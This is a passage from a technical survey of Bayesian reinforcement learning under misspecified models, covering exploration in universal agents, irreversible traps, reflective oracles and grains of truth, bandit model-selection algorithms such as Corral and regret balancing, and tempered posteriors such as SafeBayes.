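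Lattimore's later agent BayesExp extends the idea to random environments. As *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes it, BayesExp normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. When the expected information gain from exploring exceeds a threshold, it switches for one effective horizon to the policy that maximises that gain. The threshold falls to zero over time, so the agent never permanently stops exploring. *AIXIjs* (2017) identifies this continued exploration as necessary for asymptotic optimality. In the small example, deviating from the Bayes-optimal policy would reveal which hypothesis is true, with an expected gain of 0.50 nats, so BayesExp deviates once the threshold falls below that value.

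Information gain ignores whether the information is useful. Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, gives the example of three arms with normal rewards and means of 0.6, 0.5 and $-1$. Each arm offers the same information, so an agent that seeks only information keeps pulling the third arm long after it is clearly the worst. Leike proposes a measure on the scale of rewards:

$$\mathrm{EP}(h_t)=\sum_\nu b_t(\nu)\,\big|V^*_\nu(h_t)-V^{\pi^*_\nu}_\xi(h_t)\big|.$$

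For each hypothesis $\nu$, exploration potential takes the best policy for $\nu$ and compares its value under $\nu$ with its value under the agent's mixture. In the small example, carrying on as before is worth 0.3 under both the first hypothesis and the mixture, so it contributes nothing. Deviating is worth 1 under the second hypothesis but 0.2 under the mixture. Weighting this gap of 0.8 by the second hypothesis's probability of 0.2 gives an exploration potential of $0.2\times0.8=0.16$, which stays the same as long as the agent never deviates. The agent can compute this number without knowing which hypothesis is true, so it can tell that its exploration is unfinished even though its beliefs have stopped changing. Leike proves that if the potential goes to zero, an agent that acts greedily on its estimates approaches optimal behaviour. The converse also holds if every environment in the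 class has a clearly unique best policy.

### Irreversible mistakes

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy from its current position, not from the start. Suppose the first hypothesis in the small example is true and deviating gives a reward of 0 forever. Thompson sampling will still eventually deviate, and from then on it receives 0 instead of 0.3 per step. Since every action now gives 0, no policy could do better from there, and the agent counts as asymptotically optimal.

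No agent can do well under both hypotheses. If it deviates at the start with probability $q$, it loses an average of $0.3q$ per step when deviation is fatal and $0.7(1-q)$ when it is rewarding. Setting $q=0.7$ minimizes the larger loss, making both 0.21 per step. Every algorithm's worst-case regret therefore grows in proportion to the horizon in a class that contains such traps.

Leike and colleagues have to assume that the true environment is recoverable in order to bound regret. This means that an agent that behaves as badly as possible for $t$ steps and then switches to the best policy must have, for large $t$, almost the same prospects as one that followed the best policy all along. Thompson sampling's regret per step then goes to zero, given some conditions on discounting. Many finite environments without traps are recoverable if the effective horizon grows. Under geometric discounting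 the horizon stays fixed, so recovery must become ever faster for the assumption to hold.

Neither theorem gives a rate, and the early losses can be large. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which one arm is known to give a reward of $1-\varepsilon$. Of the $n$ other arms, one gives 1 and the rest give 0. With $n=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a horizon of 1,000 pulls, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the known arm and has a regret of 10. Thompson sampling tries the other arms one after another until it finds the best, and has a regret of about 500.

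Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger negative result about dangerous environments. If near-maximal reward forever is unattainable in the true environment, then with probability one, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either makes any given event happen or the event becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. For an agent in the real world, being unable to destroy itself would usually mean a great loss of capacity.

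In the proof, an agent tries some course of action only finitely often. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever once the agent tries that course of action again. The agent would be far from optimal in that environment, so an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. If each attempt at something dangerous has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7 per cent.

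A slightly weaker version of the result covers weakly optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues class Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, which Leike and colleagues had left open, and say that both it and BayesExp end up destroyed or incapacitated. They conclude that it may be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. Their alternative agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, whom it consults less and less often. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, and it is only as safe as the mentor's behaviour.

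Researchers still judge universal agents by asymptotic optimality. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, uses a version that allows a permanent shortfall of $\varepsilon$. The shortfall is still measured against the best policy from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap can meet the standard.

### Agents that must model agents like themselves

Even the class of all computable environments may not contain the true environment if the world includes other agents. AIXI uses this class but is not itself computable. If two AIXI agents interact, each one's environment includes the other and so falls outside its class.

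Restricting the agents to computable programs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a program predicts the next bit of any sequence. A second program can run the first and output the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, and the first program gets every bit wrong.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer stated the general problem in 1993. They showed that if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict each other and come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the Bayes-optimal responses to beliefs over that same class. For a long time, researchers found only small classes like this, and they proved several impossibility theorems.

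Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid the contradiction. A reflective oracle answers questions about randomised programs that may consult the oracle. Given a program, a history and a number $p$, it returns whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

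A program can ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the program would always output 1, and the answer would again be wrong. The oracle can be consistent only if it answers by a fair coin toss. The program's probability of outputting 1 is then exactly 1/2, which is the case in which the oracle is allowed to randomise.

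Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used such oracles in 2016 to build the first large class with a grain of truth. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write that the earlier work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Their class contains all computable strategies and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. It is also limit computable, so programs can approximate its members.

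Wyeth and colleagues show that Bayesian players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium when they know the game and repeat it indefinitely. If the players also have to learn the game, the convergence theorem applies to players who use Thompson sampling. A grain of truth means that the agent's hypothesis class contains the other players, but it doesn't make a Bayes-optimal agent explore.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice and so cooperates. If their priors contain a grain of truth, these agents converge to a state in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs,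 though those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

Reflective oracles also help a predictor when the full truth lies outside its class. Suppose that every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. No computable model describes the whole sequence. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that the original form of Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn the rule for the even bits. They chose the odd bits with the help of the predictor's own forecasts, which only a process outside its class could do. (A version that rescales the forecasts to sum to one does learn such rules.)

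Kusum proves that a universal predictor with a reflective oracle learns every computable rule of this kind, including rules that only confine a probability to an interval. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. With a reflective oracle, this hypothesis is in the predictor's class, so the usual bound on log-loss applies to it. If $d_t$ is the distance between the forecast at step $t$ and the interval that the rule allows, then

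$$2\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t d_t^2\Big]\le (K+C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length of the rule's shortest description and $C$ is a constant. If $K+C$ is 100 bits, the predictor misses the interval by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average, however long the sequence. The rule stands for a whole set of possible environments, an idea that imprecise versions of AIXI extend from prediction to action.

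## Keeping several classes and letting the data choose

A designer rarely needs every computable environment and is more often unsure between a few candidates. For example, demand may be linear or curved, the best headline may or may not depend on the reader, and yesterday's action may or may not affect today's reward. The designer can give the agent all the candidates and let it learn which one works best. Including an unnecessary class wastes a little data, but an agent that lacks the right class can lose reward forever. Statisticians routinely choose between models this way, usually by cross-validation, which tests each model on data not used to fit it.

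The comparison has a greater downside for an agent that chooses its own data, because the agent has to act to compare the candidates, and acting on a poor one loses reward.

### One prior over several classes

The fully Bayesian version needs no new theory. If class $m$ has weight $w_m$ and its own prior $b_0(\theta\mid m)$, then

$$b_0(\theta)=\sum_m w_m\,b_0(\theta\mid m)$$

is an ordinary prior over the union of the classes. The agent's uncertainty about the class is now part of its belief state, and the Bayes-optimal policy takes it into account.

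Suppose the agent with ten pulls and a safe arm that pays 0.5 gives equal weight to the all-or-nothing class and the coin with a known chance of 0.4. The first pull of the uncertain arm succeeds with probability 0.4 under both classes, so the result doesn't change their weights. But a success raises the expected reward of the next pull to 0.7, because an all-or-nothing arm that has paid once will always pay. Trying the uncertain arm gives an expected total reward of 5.77, compared with 5 for never trying it. The agent would explore even if it gave the all-or-nothing class only 9 per cent of the weight.

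Data shift weight between classes through the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a class gives to the data, averaged over its own prior:

$$\frac{b_t(1)}{b_t(2)}=\frac{w_1}{w_2}\cdot\frac{P(\text{data}\mid 1)}{P(\text{data}\mid 2)},\qquad P(\text{data}\mid m)=\int P(\text{data}\mid\theta)\,b_0(\theta\mid m)\,d\theta.$$

Suppose a simple class contains only the coin with a 0.4 chance of heads, and a flexible class contains every coin, with a uniform prior. After six heads in ten tosses, the marginal likelihoods are 0.00053 for the simple class and 0.00043 for the flexible one. The simple class is slightly favoured, even though the flexible class contains a coin that fits much better, because the flexible class spreads its probability evenly over all eleven possible numbers of heads. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are about 400 to 1 in favour of the flexible class, while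 after 40 heads in 100 they are about 8 to 1 in favour of the simple one. The odds against the simple class grow exponentially with the number of tosses if it is wrong, but the odds in its favour grow only like the square root if it is right, because the flexible class's posterior also concentrates around the right chance.

This built-in preference for simplicity depends on the priors inside the classes, and a vague prior that is harmless for estimation within a class can change which class is favoured. Suppose that in the simple class an arm pays the same on average as the safe arm, while in the flexible class the difference is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The agent pulls the arm 100 times, with noise of standard deviation 1, and earns an average of 0.3 more per pull than the safe arm pays. With $s=1$, the odds are 8.6 to 1 in favour of the flexible class. With $s=100$,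 they are 11 to 1 in favour of the simple class, although the flexible class's estimate of the difference barely changes, from 0.297 to 0.300.

The list must also contain the truth. If it doesn't, the weight goes to whichever class fits best, and the problems that arise when every model is wrong remain. As with the dogmatic prior, two classes that disagree only about an arm the agent never pulls keep their initial odds.

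### Thompson sampling with a mixture prior

Planning exactly with a prior over several classes is as hard as any other Bayes-adaptive problem. *Thompson Sampling with a Mixture Prior* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2022) uses Thompson sampling instead. Its algorithm, MixTS, draws a class according to the current weights, then draws parameters from the posterior within that class. Every result updates the weights and the posterior within every class. These updates are easy to compute when each class has, for example, a Beta prior for coin flips or a normal prior for normal rewards.

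For bandits whose rewards are linear in $d$ known features, with noise of scale $\sigma$, Hong and colleagues bound the Bayesian regret with $M$ classes by

$$6\sigma d\sqrt{c_1T\ln(dT)}+2\sigma\sqrt{MT\ln T}+c_2,$$

where $c_2$ grows only like a power of $\ln T$. The first term is the cost of learning the parameters once the class is known. It shrinks to zero as the priors within the classes become narrower, because $c_1$ does. The second term is the cost of identifying the class. Initial weights don't appear in the bound, so an agent that is 99 per cent sure of the class gets the same guarantee as one with no idea. Hong and colleagues regard this as a weakness of their analysis.

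They tested the method on a task built from the CIFAR-100 collection of labelled images. One of 100 categories was the hidden target. In each round the agent chose one of ten images, at least one of which was from the target category. Choosing a target image gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and choosing any other image gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.1. The mixture prior came from clustering 1,000 simulated earlier tasks. Over 500 rounds, MixTS collected more reward than Thompson sampling with either an uninformative prior or a single normal prior fitted to the same earlier tasks. It also beat two selection methods from the adversarial bandit literature, including one that kept updating its candidates.

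The rewards here were neither linear nor normal, so all the Thompson sampling methods had the wrong likelihood, and the advantage held under some misspecification. The theorem's bound is too loose to explain this result. With 100 classes, 500 rounds and $\sigma=0.5$, its second term alone is 557, while an agent that never found a target image would lose only 400.

### Candidates that are whole algorithms

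Often the candidates have no common likelihood. One might be Thompson sampling with a linear model and another a rule that adds a bonus to arms whose rewards are uncertain. The designer then needs a master algorithm, which picks one candidate per round, takes the action it recommends and passes the reward back to it. Usually only the chosen candidate learns from the round. *Model selection for contextual bandits* (2019) describes the difficulty of identifying the right class while making decisions that can't be reversed.

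Suppose candidate A always earns 0.6 per round. Candidate B earns 0.5 per round for its first 1,000 turns, while it explores, and 0.8 after that. Over 10,000 rounds on its own, B would earn 7,700 and A 6,000. A master that compares average rewards and gives B one round in twenty will give it only 500 turns. B never finishes exploring, so the master records an average of 0.5 for B and 0.6 for A. These averages are accurate, but B would do much better if it had more turns.

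*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) proves that no master can solve this problem in general. The paper constructs an environment and two candidates for which every master's regret grows in proportion to $T$, even though one of the candidates would have constant regret if it ran alone. The construction relies on candidates that behave completely differently when a master runs them. To exclude such cases, the paper requires candidates to be stable, meaning that their regret must not grow too fast when their feedback becomes noisier.

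The master algorithm, Corral, chooses candidates at random and corrects for how rarely it chooses each one. If it picks a candidate with probability 1/20, it multiplies the loss it reports to that candidate by 20, and it reports a loss of zero in rounds when it picks another. This feedback is correct on average, but the losses reported when the candidate is picked are 20 times larger. Exp3, a common bandit algorithm, would make a poor master because it lowers a losing candidate's probability exponentially. Corral lowers it more slowly, so that its inverse grows only linearly with the candidate's accumulated losses. Corral also raises the learning rate for a candidate whose probability has become small, so the candidate can recover quickly if it improves.

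Let a candidate's regret on its own be $d\sqrt T$. For most of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues examine, Corral's regret against that candidate's benchmark is, up to logarithms, at most

$$\frac M\eta+T\eta+d^2T\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the initial learning rate. If the designer knows $d$ and sets $\eta=\sqrt{M/T}/d$, this is of order $d\sqrt{MT}$. With the default $\eta=\sqrt{M/T}$ it is of order $d^2\sqrt{MT}$. Not knowing how good the best candidate is costs a further factor of $d$, and the same factor appears in quite different methods.

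Corral can also choose between priors. If it runs $M$ copies of Thompson sampling with different priors, one of which is correct, its regret is of order $\sqrt{MTK}\,H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the identity of the best arm under the correct prior. Thompson sampling with the correct prior has a bound of order $\sqrt{KTH}$. With nine priors and $H=1$, Corral's bound is three times as large. MixTS wastes less data here because it updates every prior after every pull, but it needs a likelihood for each class.

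### Regret balancing

A second family of masters keeps the candidates' regrets roughly equal. If each of $M$ candidates incurs no more regret than the best one would have incurred alone, the total is at most $M$ times the best candidate's regret. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan (2020) introduced the idea in *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection*. Their version needs an upper bound on the best candidate's regret, and they prove that near-optimal regret requires knowing such a bound.

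In *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020) assume that each candidate comes with a claimed regret bound of $d_i\sqrt n$ after $n$ turns. Some of these claims may be false, but at least one must be true. The master always gives the next turn to the candidate with the lowest claimed regret so far. It also tests whether each candidate's average reward plus its claimed regret per turn is at least as high as any other candidate's average reward, apart from noise. If the sum is clearly lower, the claim is false and the master drops the candidate.

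Let $d_*$ be the coefficient of the best candidate whose claim is true. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the master's regret is at most $Md_*\sqrt T+d_*^2\sqrt{MT}$. An example shows where the $d_*^2$ comes from. Suppose a simple candidate has a false claim of $d=1$ and a flexible one has a true claim of $d=5$. To keep $1\times\sqrt{n_1}$ equal to $5\times\sqrt{n_2}$, the master gives the simple candidate 25 turns for each turn of the flexible one. Over 10,000 rounds, the flexible candidate gets about 385 turns and may still be losing about $5/\sqrt{385}\approx0.25$ per turn. The simple candidate can lose that much per turn without failing the test, or about 2,450 in total. The flexible candidate alone would have lost at most $5\times100=500$.

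The extra factor disappears at long horizons if every candidate with a false claim loses at least a fixed amount per round. The test then removes those candidates after a limited number of turns, and the leading term is $Md_*\sqrt T$.

Claimed bounds usually come from theory, which tends to overstate regret by large constants. *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2023) removes the need for claimed bounds. One of its two algorithms starts with a low estimate of each candidate's coefficient and doubles it whenever the test fails. The other estimates the coefficient directly from the gap between the candidate's average reward and the highest average. The regret bound has the same form as before, but $d_*$ now measures the best candidate's actual regret in the run, not its expected regret.

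That difference lets a master outperform all its candidates. In one example, two versions of an algorithm that explores by adding a bonus to uncertain arms were run on five arms with very noisy rewards. Some runs of each version found the best arm quickly and others got stuck. A master with both versions as candidates is more likely to have at least one good run to follow, and its average regret was lower than either version's. When all the candidates were copies of one unreliable algorithm, the doubling method had a regret of 431 and Corral had 5,498.

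The two data-driven methods shared the lowest regret on five of six artificial tasks. On the sixth, which was to choose how much to explore in a five-armed bandit, an ordinary bandit algorithm that treated the candidates as arms did best, although it has no guarantee when used this way. Balancing with a grid of claimed bounds came last of seven methods on five of the six tasks, because it had to try several copies of each candidate. *Best of Both Worlds Model Selection* (2022) extends regret balancing to rewards that an adversary chooses.

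### Bayesian selection among algorithms

Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Bayesian Online Model Selection*, combine balancing with posterior sampling. Their master, B-MS, has a prior over environments and pools the results of all the candidates in one posterior. After giving each candidate one turn, it draws a mean reward $\tilde\mu(a)$ for every action from the posterior in each round, and calculates for each candidate $i$

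$$\phi(i)=\sum_{\text{turns of }i}\Big(\max_{a'}\tilde\mu(a')-\tilde\mu(a)\Big),$$

where $a$ is the action the candidate took on that turn. This is the regret the candidate would have so far if the drawn rewards were the true ones. The candidate with the lowest $\phi$ gets the turn. A candidate with few turns has had little opportunity to accumulate regret, so the master keeps returning to it. If each candidate is simply a fixed arm, $\phi$ is zero for the arm that looks best in the draw, and B-MS becomes ordinary Thompson sampling.

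To state the guarantee, let $d_i(\nu)$ be the smallest number such that candidate $i$'s regret in environment $\nu$ stays below $d_i(\nu)\sqrt n$ after every number of turns $n$, with high probability. Then $d^*$ is the value for the best candidate in the environment where the best candidate does worst, $d^*=\max_\nu\min_i d_i(\nu)$. Up to logarithms, the Bayesian regret of B-MS is of order

$$d^*M\sqrt T+\sqrt{MT}.$$

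The bound is linear in $d^*$, whereas balancing without prior knowledge has a square. Afshar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the prior and caution that one can't directly compare a bound on average regret with bounds that hold in each environment. The definitions differ as well:

| Method | What the designer must supply | What the coefficient $d$ measures | Regret up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
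| Corral, tuned | stable candidates and the value of $d$ | regret of the candidate used for tuning | $d\sqrt{MT}$ |
| Corral, untuned | stable candidates | regret of any chosen candidate | $d^2\sqrt{MT}$ |
| Balancing with elimination | a claimed bound for each candidate, at least one of them true | best true claim | $dM\sqrt T+d^2\sqrt{MT}$ |
| Data-driven balancing | only the candidates | best candidate's regret in the actual run | $dM\sqrt T+d^2\sqrt{MT}$ |
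| B-MS | correct prior over environments | best candidate's regret in the least favourable environment | $dM\sqrt T+\sqrt{MT}$, on average over the prior |

A single rare environment in which every candidate does badly makes $d^*$ large for B-MS, and the bound is no better in the easier environments. The proof also appears to have a gap. One lemma assumes that the candidate with the lowest total regret also has low regret per turn, but a bad candidate can have the lowest total because it has had few turns. The argument may be repairable, because such a candidate has by definition accumulated little regret so far.

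In experiments, B-MS performed nearly as well as the best of six versions of a bonus-based algorithm whose exploration constants ranged from 0.01 to 10. Another experiment had eight ordinary arms, one of which was best, and three poor arms whose rewards encoded the best arm's number in binary. Thompson sampling ignores such arms, as it did in the experiment with sixteen possible tasks. One of B-MS's candidates incorporated this code, which helped B-MS achieve lower regret than Thompson sampling.

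The theorem assumes that the master's prior is correct, so B-MS doesn't remove uncertainty about the prior. Afshar and colleagues tested a case where that assumption fails. They used two arms and a prior narrow enough to carry as much weight as 400 pulls of each arm, and the master's prior favoured the wrong arm. The master recovered if one of the candidates was Thompson sampling with the correct prior, but it did not perform competitively if all the candidates had wrong priors too. Letting every candidate learn from every pull helped in all cases.

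### No free choice between nested classes

The factor of $d$ that separates methods with and without prior knowledge comes at least partly from the problem itself. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, study nested classes of policies $\Pi_1\subset\Pi_2\subset\dots$ for an agent that sees a description of the current situation before each action. An agent that knows which class $\Pi_m$ to use can keep its regret to order $\sqrt{KT\ln|\Pi_m|}$. Without that knowledge, an agent can still achieve this rate for the smallest class containing the best policy if it sees the reward every action would have given, but not if it sees only the reward of the action it took.

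Their construction has three actions. In each round, one of actions 1 and 2 pays 1 and the other pays 0. Action 3 always pays $\tfrac12+\tfrac\Delta4$. The small class contains only the policy "always take action 3". The large class adds $k$ rules that choose between actions 1 and 2. Either all these rules are right half the time, or one of them is right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac\Delta2$. Action 3 therefore pays $\Delta/4$ more than guessing and $\Delta/4$ less than the good rule, if one exists.

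Taking action 1 or 2 reveals how every rule would have done in that round, while action 3 reveals nothing. The agent needs about $\ln k/\Delta^2$ revealing rounds just to find out whether a good rule exists, because with many rules one of them will look good by luck. If there is no good rule, these rounds add about $\ln k/\Delta$ to its regret. An agent that must keep its regret against the small class to at most $C\sqrt T$ therefore can't take that many revealing rounds when $\Delta$ is around $\ln k/(C\sqrt T)$. It then misses the good rule when there is one and loses about $\Delta T$, or $(\ln k/C)\sqrt T$.

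Suppose $\ln k=100$ and $T$ is one million, and ignore constants. An agent with $C=1$ has regret of 1,000 against the small class but may have 100,000 against the large one. With $C=10$, both figures are 10,000. An agent that knew it needed the large class could also get 10,000, and one that knew the small class was enough would have no regret. The designer can choose $C$ but can't avoid the trade-off, and Marinov and Zimmert give an algorithm that achieves every point on it, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the number of classes and actions.

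In this form, the lower bound for fixed random environments covers algorithms that choose a policy before seeing the current situation. Marinov and Zimmert prove a weaker result for all algorithms. For any $\alpha$ with $\tfrac12 \le \alpha < 1$, no algorithm can guarantee regret of order $(\ln|\Pi_m|)^{1-\alpha}T^\alpha$ for every class at once. If the environment can react to the agent, a trade-off similar to the first applies to every algorithm.

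The B-MS bound is compatible with this result. Its $d^*$ comes from the hardest environment, so it corresponds to the point where both figures are 10,000. A Bayesian agent also chooses a point on the trade-off, and its prior determines which one. The more probability the prior gives to a good rule, the more the agent will explore to find one.

### Choosing what counts as the state

The candidates may also be different descriptions of the state. Suppose an agent has two buttons and earns 1 whenever it presses a different one from last time. If its state includes the last button it pressed, it can earn 1 in every round. If it treats the problem as a two-armed bandit, it will see each button's reward rate change with its own behaviour. More data doesn't help, as with the missing clock, because pressing the same button every time earns almost nothing and choosing at random with fixed probabilities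 earns at most 0.5 per round on average.

Including everything in the state is safe but slows learning. A state that records the last twenty presses also makes the problem Markov, but it has about a million possible values, and the agent would have to learn about each one separately when a state with two values would have been enough.

Likelihoods can mislead here, because a description that puts every history into a single state predicts its own next state perfectly. The agent has to compare descriptions on something they have in common, such as rewards.

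Odalric-Ambrym Maillard, Rémi Munos and Daniil Ryabko gave the first regret bound for this problem in 2011. The agent has a finite list of functions that turn histories into states, and at least one of them yields an MDP. The agent doesn't know which one, but it can keep its regret against the best policy for that MDP to order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps. In 2019 Ronald Ortner and colleagues improved this to order $\sqrt T$ for MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Ignoring constants, this reduces the regret over a million steps from 10,000 to 1,000.

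The idea resembles the test in regret balancing. If a description gives an MDP, an agent that plans with it should earn nearly as much as it expects. If the agent earns clearly less, it can discard the description. A description that leaves out relevant history may pass this test if the agent earns as much as it expected, but then keeping the description does no harm by that standard.

Traps rule out such guarantees for state descriptions, as they do for universal agents, because the agent may have to act on a wrong description before it can reject it. The problem is milder in contextual bandits, where actions don't affect later situations. Agarwal and colleagues suggest giving Corral one candidate for each way of representing the context, which works well if one of the representations captures the problem.

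### Gaussian processes with unknown smoothness

When the actions form a continuum, such as all possible prices or temperatures, the agent needs to know how far one result generalises to nearby actions. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. Its kernel gives the covariance between two points, for example

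$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big).$$

The length scale $\ell$ determines how smooth the function is. If the agent measures the function exactly at one point, the standard deviation at a distance of 0.1 falls to 20 per cent of its original value when $\ell=0.5$, but only to 99 per cent when $\ell=0.05$. An agent that uses the longer scale may rule out a region where the function has a narrow peak.

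Most designers choose the length scale that maximises the marginal likelihood of the data so far. If the function is smooth wherever the agent has looked and has a narrow peak elsewhere, the data support a long scale. With a long scale, the agent is confident about the region it hasn't examined, so it doesn't look there. Adam Bull proved in 2011 that a popular optimisation method may never find the optimum if it estimates its parameters this way.

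Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause published the first method with a guarantee in 2019. It slowly reduces the length scale as the agent collects data, regardless of the values observed. Functions that fit a long scale also belong to the classes for shorter scales, so once the scale is short enough for the class to contain the true function, every later class contains it too. Regret per round goes to zero if the scale shrinks slowly enough for the agent to learn faster than the class grows. But the method never stops reducing the scale, so it keeps exploring for finer and finer detail long after the class is large enough.

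Juliusz Ziomek, Masaki Adachi and Michael Osborne addressed this in 2024 by keeping several length scales at once and using regret balancing to choose between them. The method adds shorter scales from time to time but keeps the longer ones while they perform well. The regret bound of Berkenkamp and colleagues is larger than that of an agent given the right scale by a factor $g(T)$, and the new method reduces this factor to order $\log g(T)$. Both guarantees cover an unknown length scale within a given family of kernels. A function with a sudden jump lies outside that family at every length scale, and neither method was designed to detect this.

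## Changing the update rule or adding exploration

The truth may lie outside every class a designer lists, however long the list, as the function with a sudden jump does. A designer may also have good reason to keep a simple class that is known to be an approximation, since its posterior is quick to compute and its parameters are easy to interpret. But Bayes' rule assumes that the class contains the truth. One response is to keep the class but give the data less weight than Bayes' rule does, or to explore more than the posterior alone would suggest.

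### Tempered posteriors

The simplest change is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$:

$$b_t(\theta)=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\theta)^{\eta}\,b_0(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\text{data}\mid\theta')^{\eta}\,b_0(\theta')}.$$

With $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta=0$ the agent never learns. Values in between give a tempered posterior.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal prior probability. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.8 by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so six heads in ten tosses give odds of 16 to 1, or a posterior probability of 0.94. Tempering the update by raising the likelihood to the power 0.5 reduces the factor from 4 to 2. The same tosses then give odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8, and the agent needs twice as many tosses with the same share of heads to reach 0.94. With equal priors, tempering never changes which hypothesis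 is more probable.

The delay is useful because evidence can look stronger than it is when the class is wrong. If the coin's real chance is 0.8, the probability that the odds ever reach 16 to 1 in favour of 0.2 is 1/16, or about 0.06. If the real chance is 0.6, then 0.8 is still the closer hypothesis, but this probability rises to $(0.4/0.6)^2=0.44$. It falls to 0.20 at power 0.5 and to 0.06 at power 0.29, which is about what it would be if the class were right.

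### A regression that misleads Bayes' rule

The coin example comes from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014; revised 2017). The paper's main example is a regression in which ordinary Bayes predicts badly for a long time. Half the data points are "easy", with every feature and the outcome exactly zero. At the other points, the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of four features plus noise with variance 1/20. The agent considers linear models with up to 50 features, all of which assume the same noise variance at every point. The class contains the true relation between features and outcome, so only the assumption about the noise is wrong.

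The posterior nevertheless moved towards models with many irrelevant features. Over the first 100 points, the average squared error was about three times that of the best model in the class. Allowing 100 features instead of 50 delayed the recovery further. When the noise was constant, ordinary Bayes did very well and the extra features did no harm.

The bad predictions come from averaging over models. A Bayesian forecast is a mixture of models, and a mixture can fit the data better than any of its members. Here the overfitted models make similar predictions at the easy points and different ones elsewhere, so the spread of their mixture is narrow at the easy points and wide elsewhere, like the spread of the real data. This gives the mixture a good log-loss, even though the average of the models' predictions is poor.

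Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm chooses the power $\eta$ from the data:

1. Take a grid of powers, in this case 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each power, go through the data in order and compute the tempered posterior from the points before the current one.
3. Record the average log-loss on the current point of a hypothesis drawn from that posterior.
4. Choose the power with the lowest total.

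The third step scores each hypothesis separately instead of their mixture. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses assign an outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their mixture assigns it 0.5, which gives a log-loss of 0.69, but the average of their separate log-losses is 1.20. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior that is spread over hypotheses that disagree. Choosing $\eta$ by the mixture's log-loss, as a Bayesian would naturally do, gave values close to 1 and didn't help.

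In a simpler version of the regression, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4, close to the 0.5 that a rough calculation gives. The best-fitting constant variance is 1/40 because half the points have no noise, but the noise variance at the informative points is 1/20. The likelihood therefore counts each informative point about twice, which a power of 0.5 would correct. In the main experiments, SafeBayes predicted far better than ordinary Bayes when the class was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to cause trouble, and they leave open how often real data behave this way.

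### When the agent chooses its data

Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes finds the pseudo-true model if its posteriors are averaged over time. The proof assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, a bound on the ratio of the probabilities that any two hypotheses give an observation, and a prior with enough weight near the pseudo-true model. The first assumption fails for an agent that chooses its own data. SafeBayes compares all the powers on the same data, but an agent using a different power would have taken different actions and seen different results.

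Even the ideal power would not help the firm that alternates between prices of 6 and 4. Tempering multiplies each change in its log-odds by $\eta$, so at power 0.5 the drifts of $-2$ and $+2$ become $-1$ and $+1$. The firm still charges each price half the time and loses 2.5 per period, though its belief swings more slowly. For the firm that locks into one price, smaller steps make early luck matter less and the prior matter more. Tempering can help an agent find the pseudo-true model more reliably, but it can't help when that model depends on the agent's actions.

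The warning about overconfidence still applies. Thompson sampling with a tempered posterior keeps trying alternatives for longer, which may prevent it from abandoning a good arm after a few bad results. A Bayes-optimal planner that accounts for its own slower updating would instead explore less.

### Feel-good Thompson sampling

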